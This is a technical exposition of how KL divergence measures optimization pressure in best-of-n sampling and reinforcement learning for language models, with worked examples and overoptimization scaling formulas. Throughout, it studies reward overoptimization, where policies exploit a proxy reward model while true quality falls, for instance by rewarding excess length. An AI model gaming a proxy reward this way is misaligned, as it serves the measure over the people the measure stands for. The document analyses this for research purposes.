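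A developer who samples until a response clears a fixed threshold can estimate the KL divergence from the number of draws, M, alone. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) exactly equals the KL divergence. The estimate is zero if the first draw succeeds and 2.08 nats if the first success comes on the fifth draw. This method works even when responses repeat, and it doesn't require probabilities from the model.

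### A second proof, and when equality holds

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same bound by a different method, which also gives conditions for equality. The proof uses the data processing inequality, by which applying the same operation to samples from two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between the distributions.

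The proof starts from the exponential distribution, which has density e^(−x) for positive x. Mapping each exponential draw to the reward at the same quantile can produce any distribution of rewards. This mapping never decreases, so the highest of n rewards corresponds to the largest of n exponential draws, a result from Alfréd Rényi's 1953 work on order statistics.

That reduces the problem to comparing the largest of n exponential draws with a single draw. The ratio of their densities is n(1 − e^(−x))ⁿ⁻¹. Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) turns it into n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Mapping exponential draws to rewards, and then rewards to responses, cannot increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between the policies.

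Equality holds if neither step loses information. For that, Mroueh requires infinitely many possible responses, a different reward for each, and a reward distribution with no jumps or flat stretches. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the formula is always slightly too high for n ≥ 2, though the difference is negligible for long responses.

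The proof also covers ties, which Beirami and colleagues had excluded by assumption. Mroueh requires only that some random rule can recover the responses from the rewards, for both the reference policy and the best-of-n policy. Choosing among tied responses in proportion to their original probabilities satisfies this. Ties matter because many rewards are coarse. If the proxy reward is whether a program passes its tests, and the reference policy passes 10% of the time, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however many programs it samples and however varied they are. An open-ended task can therefore behave like the short list of responses in the table.

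### One pool of samples for every n

The formula gives the horizontal coordinate of each point on a best-of-n curve without sampling, but the average gold reward has to be estimated from samples. The obvious method is to draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, record its gold reward, and repeat. At n = 1,000, each measurement uses a thousand responses, and this method doesn't reuse them for other values of n.

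The appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, describes a more efficient method. It draws one pool of N responses, where N is at least as large as the largest n being studied, and sorts them from worst to best by proxy reward. For every possible group of n responses from the pool, it takes the gold reward of the highest-ranked response, then averages these rewards over all groups.

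Nobody has to list the groups. The response ranked i wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, and there are C(i − 1, n − 1) ways to choose them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The total number of groups is C(N, n), so the response ranked i gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

With a pool of four and n = 2, there are six pairs. The worst response never wins, the second wins one pair, the third wins two and the best wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose the gold rewards, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, so that the proxy's favourite isn't really the best. The same four responses give a whole curve:

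| n | Worst | Second | Third | Best | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The estimated gold reward rises and then falls, as on a full-scale overoptimization curve. Each estimate is correct on average because every group is a fair set of n draws from the reference policy. This holds even when responses repeat, so repetition distorts only the horizontal coordinate.

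Drawing a separate set of responses for each n from 1 to 64 takes 2,080 responses to get one winner per n, whereas a single pool needs 64. The saving shrinks as n approaches N because the groups overlap more. At n = N there is only one group, so the estimate is as noisy as a single best-of-N run, and only averaging over many questions reduces the noise.

The WebGPT researchers had no gold reward for this calculation, so they scored the samples that best-of-n selected with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. This second model predicted human preferences well for n up to 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at larger n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too.

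### Win rate

Some researchers report best-of-n results as a win rate, the probability that a response from the optimized policy gets a higher proxy reward than a fresh response from the reference policy, with ties counting as half a win. Without ties, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1). The n samples and the fresh response are all equally likely to have the highest proxy reward, and best-of-n loses only when the fresh response has it.

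Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate against the reference policy is at most n/(n + 1). It falls short of this bound by at most (n − 1)δ/2, where δ is the largest probability of any response. The bound is therefore accurate when nδ is far below 1, a milder condition than the one for KL divergence. With two equally likely answers, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the reference policy's responses tie with the best one.

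Win rate is easy to interpret, but it is a poor axis for heavy optimization because it saturates. It rises from 50% at n = 1 to 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64. From n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 it rises only from 99.9% to 99.998%, while the KL divergence increases by about 4 nats. Win rate is also computed from the proxy reward, so it can keep rising while the gold reward falls.

### Is n itself a fair unit?

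For plain best-of-n on open-ended prompts, n and KL divergence determine each other, and the table converts between them. The winner's density is n·exp((n − 1)·log u), which is an exponential tilt, meaning a reweighting of the reference policy by the exponential of a scaled reward. Here the reward is log u and the scale is n − 1, so the sample count directly sets the strength of the tilt.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-n exactly matches the policy tilted by the proxy reward itself, at the same KL divergence, only if that reward is a linear function of log u. For other rewards the two policies differ somewhat, but the difference per token approaches zero as responses get longer if the total reward is a sum of local rewards and n grows exponentially with length.

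The same sample count can give different KL divergences for different reference policies. In the table above, n = 1,000 gives 5.9 nats for a policy with 10,000 equally likely responses and 2.3 nats for one with ten. A heavily fine-tuned model may give much the same answer every time, so drawing more samples has little effect. Two curves plotted against n can therefore differ just because one reference policy is more varied than the other.

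The sample count n is also a poor measure of optimization pressure when selection is softer. In soft best-of-n, a sampler draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the proxy reward and the experimenter sets the selection strength β. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and show that the KL divergence is at most log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)) ). With n = 64 and β = 1, this bound is 0.97 nats, less than a third of the KL divergence for ordinary best-of-64. At β = 0, every response is equally likely to be picked, so the divergence is zero for any n.

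As n grows with β fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy of strength β, and its KL divergence from the reference policy levels off. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that soft best-of-n with finite n is always closer to the reference policy than the tilted policy is. It also criticizes bounds that depend only on n and the range of the rewards, because they ignore how often the reference policy produces high-reward responses. Those bounds can stay well above the true divergence even as n goes to infinity.

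The effect of a given n also depends on response length. If the reward of a long response is the sum of many small rewards, good and bad stretches cancel out and most responses end up close to the average, so the same n raises the reward per token much less for an essay than for a sentence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that in this case, raising the average reward per token by a fixed amount takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. For example, if token rewards are independent and normally distributed, raising the average by half the standard deviation of a single token's reward takes roughly 750 samples for a 40-token response and 150,000 for an 80-token one.

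Selecting in stages avoids this problem. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a scorer that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. At each stage, the reference policy writes n fixed-length continuations, and the sampler keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. This blockwise version reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared selection over 16-token blocks with selection over whole 256-token responses on 1,024 prompts. Blockwise selection with n = 4 beat ordinary best-of-16 on worst-case reward across several objectives.

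Mudgal and colleagues add up the best-of-n formula over the blocks, so the KL divergence of a blockwise policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n per block. A 256-token response has 16 blocks of 16 tokens, so with n = 4 the bound is 16 × 0.64, or about 10.2 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 70,000 samples to reach that divergence. Best-of-4 on whole responses generates the same number of tokens as the blockwise version, 1,024 per prompt, but its KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats.

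## KL divergence from a reference policy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, experimenters have to measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, because there is no formula for it as there is for best-of-n sampling. Training changes the network's parameters, which changes the probability of every token.

### From tokens to whole responses

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging over the optimized policy's responses gives the formula that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use for text:

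KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ].

The inner divergence compares the two policies' predictions for the next token after the same opening. The expectation E is over responses sampled from the optimized policy, so the comparison uses openings that this policy tends to generate, even if the reference policy rarely generates them.

If the KL divergence per token averages 0.01 nats and every response has 500 tokens, the KL divergence over the whole response is 500 × 0.01 = 5 nats. The change to each token is slight, about the same as raising a token's probability from 50% to 57% in a choice between two. But 5 nats is about the KL divergence of best-of-400 sampling on an open-ended prompt.

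Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so experimenters estimate the KL divergence from samples. In the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the policy generates a response, another pass through the network gives the log-probability of each generated token, and the estimate is the policy's total log-probability minus the reference policy's. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative for any response that the reference policy was more likely to write.

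John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, suggested two alternatives to the plain log-ratio in an informal note. The first adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log-ratio. The added term averages zero, so the estimate is still correct on average, and the sum is never negative. The second is half the square of the log-ratio, which is biased but works well when the two policies are close. In Tang and Munos's simulations, both had smaller errors than the plain log-ratio when samples were few, but with many samples the squared version did worse because of its bias.

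Rare responses can make any of these estimates badly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched automatically for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. If a policy produced that sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats. An experimenter who sampled 100 responses would miss the sequence 37% of the time, and the plain log-ratio estimate would then be −0.01 nats.

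### What the reading depends on

Papers differ in whether they give KL divergence per response or per token. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue story excerpts with 24 more tokens and allowed it 10 nats, or 0.42 nats per token, when the goal was cheerful text. That is twice the KL divergence of the 500-token example per response and about 40 times as much per token. The per-response figure is the one that converts into sample counts and bits of selection, because those also apply to whole responses, but it rises with length. If the policy in the 500-token example learned to write 1,000 tokens with the same shift per token, its KL divergence per response would double to 10 nats.

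The choice of reference policy also matters. Ziegler and colleagues measured KL divergence from the pretrained model when they trained summarizers, but from a model fine-tuned on books when they trained story-writers. They also sampled at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier, and included this adjustment in the reference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual reference today is the instruction-tuned model, though some developers use an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy.

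If the developer updates the reference policy during training, the KL divergence measures only the change since the last update, not the total change. For the prompt with two equally likely answers, suppose that one round of training raises the long answer's probability to 0.75 and a second round raises it to 0.9. If the developer resets the reference between rounds, the divergences for the two rounds are 0.13 and 0.07 nats, which add up to 0.20. The divergence from the original model is 0.37 nats.

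Another choice is the direction of the divergence. Many papers use "reverse KL" for the conventional version, which averages over the optimized policy's responses, and "forward KL" for the version that averages over the reference policy's responses. Tang and Munos instead use "reverse" for the version that averages over the reference policy's responses. That version, like Garrabrant's measure, is infinite if the optimized policy never gives an answer that the reference policy sometimes gives.

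Some methods make the forward version easier to estimate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse responses, with no separate reward model. Because the reference policy had already learned to imitate the better responses, the average log-ratio on held-out better responses approximates the negative of the forward divergence. Win rates rose and then fell as the forward divergence increased, much as they did with the conventional divergence.

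The measured KL divergence is an average over prompts. If 95 prompts have a divergence of 1 nat and five have 81 nats, the average is 5 nats, the same as if every prompt had a divergence of 5 nats. Taking the square root of each prompt's divergence before averaging gives 1.4, whereas taking the square root of the average gives 2.2.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a policy that had been trained too far on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and not far enough on requests for help. Its scores on the first kind of prompt were near the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while its scores on the second were still ordinary. At that stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The paper compares the two kinds of prompt by reward, not by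 KL divergence, but a single KL divergence averaged over both kinds would not show this difference.

### The penalized objective

Many developers, like Stiennon and colleagues, build a KL penalty into the training itself. They look for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the proxy reward, the average runs over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of each nat. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times a response's log-ratio from its reward, which has the same effect on average.

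The problem has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive by comparing every policy with one particular target. Define the target as

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is exponential tilting. Rearranging gives log(π/π₀) = log(π/π*) + r/β − log Z. Averaging both sides over the policy's responses turns the left side into KL(π ‖ π₀), and substituting the result into the objective cancels the reward:

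J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum.

It also has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. A policy with the same divergence and more reward would have a higher J, which is impossible. No optimizer can therefore produce a policy above the tilted policies on a plot of proxy reward against KL divergence.

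Tilting a policy multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e for every β points by which the first outscores the second. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 0 and 1, a β of 0.455 raises the better answer's probability to 0.9, and the tilted policy's divergence from the reference is 0.37 nats. As β approaches zero, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

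β itself is a poor unit of optimization pressure. If proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy's KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so doubling the scale of the reward quadruples the divergence at the same β. Training adds its own variation. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target, such as 6, 8 or 10 nats, and let the program raise β by up to 2% at a time when the divergence was too high and lower it when the divergence was too low.

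They also checked how close training came to the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence. With a known reward, they could approximate the tilted policy, which reaches that maximum, by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the trained policies scored well below the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, and further training closed most of the gap. A trained policy can thus diverge from the reference by a given number of nats without earning the most reward possible at that divergence.

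### When the code penalizes something else

A training program may not penalize the divergence that its documentation names. Many programs add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and compute the gradient by automatic differentiation. This treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the gradient omits the effect of the parameters on which responses the policy writes.

Tang and Munos show that with the plain log-ratio, the correction averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. With Schulman's version, which adds π₀/π − 1, the program instead penalizes the reversed divergence at each token.

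Reversing the divergence changes the best policy. In the two-answer example with β = 0.455, the reversed penalty gives the better answer a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the conventional KL divergence is 0.22 nats instead of 0.37. For longer responses, Tang and Munos show that the token-by-token version doesn't correspond to any divergence between whole responses.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that common implementations of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) work this way. GRPO is a popular variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Shah and colleagues trained two open-weight models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The reversed penalty gave stable training. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward penalizes the intended divergence, and it gave better results on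 every evaluation. Comparisons between runs should therefore use the measured KL divergence, because the same β can produce different penalties in different implementations.

### Why the square root

Overoptimization curves often use the square root of KL divergence, because KL divergence is quadratic for small changes in the policy. If the probability of the better of two equally likely answers rises from 50% to 55%, the divergence is 0.005 nats. If it rises to 60%, twice the change, the divergence is 0.020 nats, four times as much, and its square root doubles, as a distance would.

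The same holds for any policy. Write the new probabilities as π(y) = π₀(y)(1 + ε·h(y)), where h gives the direction of the change and ε its size. Both sets of probabilities must add up to one, so h averages zero under the reference policy. Expanding the logarithm, the term proportional to ε vanishes for that reason, leaving

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≈ ½ · ε² · E[h²].

The square root of the KL divergence is therefore proportional to ε. The reversed divergence has the same leading term, so the direction hardly matters early in training.

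*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why reward should at first grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A small policy change of size ε changes the average reward in proportion to ε, unless the starting policy is already at a peak, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to ε². Gao and colleagues adopted the square root for this reason and called it d.

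When a developer resets the reference, the square roots of the divergences also come closer to adding up than the divergences themselves. In the example with two rounds of training, the square roots of the two readings are 0.36 and 0.27, which add up to 0.63, and the square root of the divergence from the original model is 0.61. Gao and colleagues assume that d adds up in this way when they estimate the effect of retraining the reward model several times during reinforcement learning. The rule is approximate, and it fails if later training moves the policy in a different direction or undoes earlier changes.

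### How KL divergence grows during training

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the policy had wandered at random, successive changes would have partly cancelled and d would have grown only with the square root of the number of steps. The observed growth therefore suggests that successive updates kept pushing the policy in much the same direction. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats to the divergence.

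Step counts don't convert into nats in any general way, though. A policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL divergence than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. With a KL penalty, the divergence grew more slowly, and under the stronger penalties it levelled off. (Whether the penalty also helps the gold reward is a separate matter.)

PPO limits policy change in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the penalty. At each update it compares the new policy with the recent one that generated the current batch of responses. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set factor, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it in that direction. This limits how fast the policy changes but not its total distance from the initial model, because each new batch starts from the latest policy. *BFS-PO* (2026), for example, lets a token's probability rise by a factor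 of up to 1.28 per update before credit stops. Ten updates that each reached the limit would make the token almost 12 times as likely.

Penalizing divergence from the policy that generated the batch also indirectly limits divergence from the initial policy, which Gao and colleagues note grows much more slowly in a well-tuned implementation. The term "KL penalty" can refer to a penalty on either divergence. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model from scratch in some experiments, so there is no fine-tuned model to serve as a reference, and the GRPO baseline instead penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the batch. The paper reports that training collapsed without this penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty stabilizes training, but its value doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

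### Reasoning models and the missing penalty

Some developers doubted the reference penalty even before reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a coefficient of 0.001, and its KL divergences were typically below 100 nats. The penalty therefore usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 moves the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. The paper says the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

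*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for training reasoning models, removed the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought can diverge far from its starting point anyway. The passage giving this reason includes no KL figure. DAPO also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. This weakens one original reason for the penalty, which was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were reliable.

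Two papers from 2026 also train without a KL penalty. *Learning When to Think*, which trains models to decide how long to reason, sets β to zero because a penalty would discourage behaviours the starting model rarely shows, such as stopping early. *Terminal-RSI*, which trains agents to use a computer's command line, uses a version of PPO with no KL term.

Dropping the penalty has drawbacks. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles both images and text, with and without the penalty, and tested it on visual mathematics problems. The model without the penalty learned faster, but its performance later began to decline, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the theoretical reason. When β is zero, the objective doesn't depend on the starting model, so it doesn't reward keeping old abilities.

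Shah and colleagues also used the KL penalty to stabilize training. Large training runs often learn from responses that a slightly outdated copy of the policy wrote, and in their experiments this made training unstable without a suitable penalty.

Some newer penalties differ from the usual KL divergence. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights each token's log-ratio by how certain the old model was at that point. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares only the correct responses of the two policies. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly one time in ten, and training simply removes the wrong answers. The usual KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the new measure is zero because the correct answers keep their relative frequencies. It may be sensible not to penalize this change, but if the new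 measure were used as a horizontal axis, it would stay at zero throughout the improvement.

Other recent papers still use KL divergence from the starting model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses it as a penalty, typically with a fine-tuned model as the reference. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which studies image generators, tracks the divergence and finds that large, unstable values usually accompany severe reward exploitation.

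KL divergence can be measured for a run without a reference penalty, but the developer must keep a copy of the initial model and run it on the new policy's responses, because the training algorithm no longer needs that model's probabilities. KL budgets from earlier work are also hard to apply to longer responses. At 0.01 nats per token, a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens is 100 nats from its reference, ten times the 10 nats at which OpenAI's summarizers typically began to get worse.

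## How reward grows with KL divergence and where it peaks

Near the reference policy, reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Further out, no policy can gain more reward than a fixed multiple of that square root, as long as extreme rewards are rare under the reference policy. This limit accounts for the rising part of an overoptimization curve. The falling part is harder to derive, and most evidence on it comes from fitted formulas.

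### The square-root law

A reward r is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy π₀ if, for every number t,

log E₀[ exp( t(r − μ) ) ] ≤ t²σ²/2,

where E₀ averages over the reference policy's responses and μ is their average reward. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ the two sides are equal, so the condition roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Any reward confined to a range of width w also qualifies, with σ = w/2. Mroueh points out that reward models have no such range, because their last layer can output any number.

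The limit follows from the KL-penalized objective of the previous section, E[r] − β·KL. Its highest possible value is β·log E₀[exp(r/β)], which only the tilted policy reaches. Take any policy π, write K for its KL divergence from the reference policy and t for 1/β, and subtract μ from both sides:

E[r] − μ ≤ K/t + (1/t)·log E₀[ exp( t(r − μ) ) ] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and

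E[r] − μ ≤ σ·√(2K).

Mroueh concludes that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling. Only a different reference policy can raise it, for instance one whose rewards have a heavier upper tail.

For the prompt with two equally likely answers worth 0 and 1, σ is 1/2. Raising the better answer's probability to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.368 nats, so the ceiling on the gain is 0.43, and the actual gain is 0.40. The ceiling also holds when averaged over prompts, because the average of the square roots of several numbers is never more than the square root of their average.

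The same argument applied to −r limits losses. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, optimizing to a KL divergence of K nats can lower its average by at most σ·√(2K), however bad the proxy is. This is the strongest argument for using KL divergence to limit optimization, and it depends entirely on the sub-Gaussian condition, which requires extreme rewards to be rare.

### What a nat buys

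When the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, tilting can reach the ceiling. Tilting with strength t raises the average reward by tσ², leaves the spread unchanged and produces a KL divergence K of t²σ²/2 nats, so the gain is exactly σ·√(2K). Raising the average by one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats, two takes 2 nats, three takes 4.5 and four takes 8.

Best-of-n sampling gains a little less proxy reward because it reweights responses by the logarithm of their quantile instead of by the reward. The next table gives the gains in standard deviations of the proxy reward.

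| n | KL (nats) | Most that any policy can gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 19 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

Best-of-19 sampling produces a KL divergence of almost exactly two nats and raises the reward by 1.84 standard deviations, compared with a maximum of 2 standard deviations at that divergence. The gap between best-of-n and the maximum shrinks from about 9% at n = 2 to about 5% at n = 60,000.

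The same square root appeared earlier in a problem about data analysis. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) considers an analyst who computes many estimates from noisy data and then picks one to report. The reported estimate overstates the truth on average by at most σ·√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how much the choice depends on their particular values. I is log m if the analyst reports the largest of m independent normal estimates, and log(m/m₀) if the analyst reports a random member of the top m₀.

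That last quantity is the bits of selection for keeping the top m₀ out of m, expressed in nats, so in this setting a bit of selection is also a bit of information that the choice carries about the scores. For best-of-n, the information limit is looser than the KL limit. With 19 candidates it is 2.43 standard deviations, compared with 2.00 for the KL limit, because the mutual information covers all 19 scores while the KL divergence compares only the winner with an ordinary response.

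### Why noise alone gives no peak

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy adds random error to the gold reward. Suppose that under the reference policy the gold reward is normally distributed with variance σ_g², the error is an independent normal variable with variance σ_e², and the proxy reward is their sum. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the average gold reward then lies a fixed share of the way from its overall average towards that score:

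share = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_e²).

If a policy favours responses only according to their proxy reward, its gold reward rises by a constant fraction of each gain in proxy reward. That fraction is one half if the error varies as much as the gold reward does. Two nats of tilting then raise the proxy reward by 2.83 standard deviations of gold reward and the gold reward by 1.41. Ten nats raise them by 6.32 and 3.16. The gap between the two keeps widening, but the gold reward never falls.

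Gao and colleagues prove this, along with an approximate version for small errors of any shape. Since their own curves do fall, they conclude that the fall must have another cause. Either the error breaks the model's assumptions about its distribution, or the relation between proxy and gold reward changes as optimization proceeds. They mostly favor the second explanation. For example, a proxy trained on responses of ordinary length may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

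A small change to the model can produce a peak. Let x be a response's length, scaled so that under the reference policy it is normal with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the proxy reward be x and the gold reward be x − 0.2(x² − 1), which rises with length up to x = 2.5 and then falls. Tilting moves the average of x to m = √(2K), so the average gold reward becomes m − 0.2m². This average peaks at 1.25, when m = 2.5 and K is about 3.1 nats, and returns to zero at 12.5 nats.

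Mroueh gets a downturn by assuming instead that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount proportional to KL divergence. The upper bound on the gain in gold reward is then σ·√(2K) minus a multiple of a KL divergence, so the bound eventually falls. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more informative companion result shows that if the proxy's error never exceeds ε on any response, the average gold gain stays within 2ε of the average proxy gain, however large n becomes. So the gold reward can keep falling while the proxy reward rises only if the errors keep growing.

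### Gao and colleagues' formulas

After trying various shapes, Gao and colleagues settled on two formulas that give the average gold reward, measured from the reference policy's average, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Each has two fitted coefficients, α and β (this β is not the penalty coefficient):

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

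Reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0 gives d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, α − β·log d − β = 0 gives log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 2 times the peak's | 2.72 times the peak's |
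| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.39 times the peak's |

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak.) A best-of-n curve that peaks at 5 nats, or about 400 samples, thus returns to the reference policy's level at 20 nats. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt, so few experimenters will see the whole curve. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy that peaks at 5 nats stays above the reference level until about 37 nats.

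The example with length gives 1.41d − 0.4d², which is exactly the best-of-n formula. In that example, α comes from the useful part of the proxy and β from the curvature that the proxy misses. Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients similarly. They attribute the difference between α and the proxy reward's slope against d to noise, and β mostly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses. This interpretation is reasonable, but a good fit to a two-coefficient curve can't confirm it.

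The best-of-n formula's advance predictions held at n = 60,000, which is 60 times the largest n in the data used to derive it. But d, the square root of the KL divergence, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extended the curve by about 30% in d. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low KL divergences to higher ones, but that test was weaker because the researchers chose the formula after looking at the data.

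The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which is a known defect. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, the slope there can be at most σ·√2 under the square-root law. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at the origin, but it extrapolated much worse. A version with an adjustable power of d fitted best when the power was tiny, which makes it nearly identical to the logarithmic version.

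Both formulas must also fail at large d if the gold reward is sub-Gaussian. In that case the gold reward can't fall by more than σ√2·d, whereas −βd² and −βd·log d eventually fall faster than any multiple of d. The formulas summarize the range where the data lie, and they aren't reliable for predicting how bad a very heavily optimized policy will be.

Proxy rewards were harder to model than gold rewards. The square-root law suggests that the proxy reward should follow a straight line against d, and for both methods it did eventually grow roughly that way. But the best-of-n scores bent slightly downwards, so a straight line fitted them poorly, and the fitted formulas underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL divergences. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, the best-of-n gain would bend very slightly upwards, so high proxy scores might be rarer than a normal distribution implies.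 Repeated responses could also bend the curve downwards, since they make the best-of-n formula overstate the KL divergence.

For best-of-n, both coefficients varied smoothly with the reward model's number of parameters, roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every reward model size and only β fell as size increased, so with a larger reward model the peak is higher and occurs at a larger KL divergence. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence against the same reward model, though the larger policy started out better and gained less.

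### Other methods and other shapes

Rafailov and colleagues applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on pairs of responses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The formula fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

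However, a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using d on the horizontal axis, but not for choosing one formula over the other. Neither formula can fit a win rate indefinitely, because both eventually fall below zero and a win rate can't.

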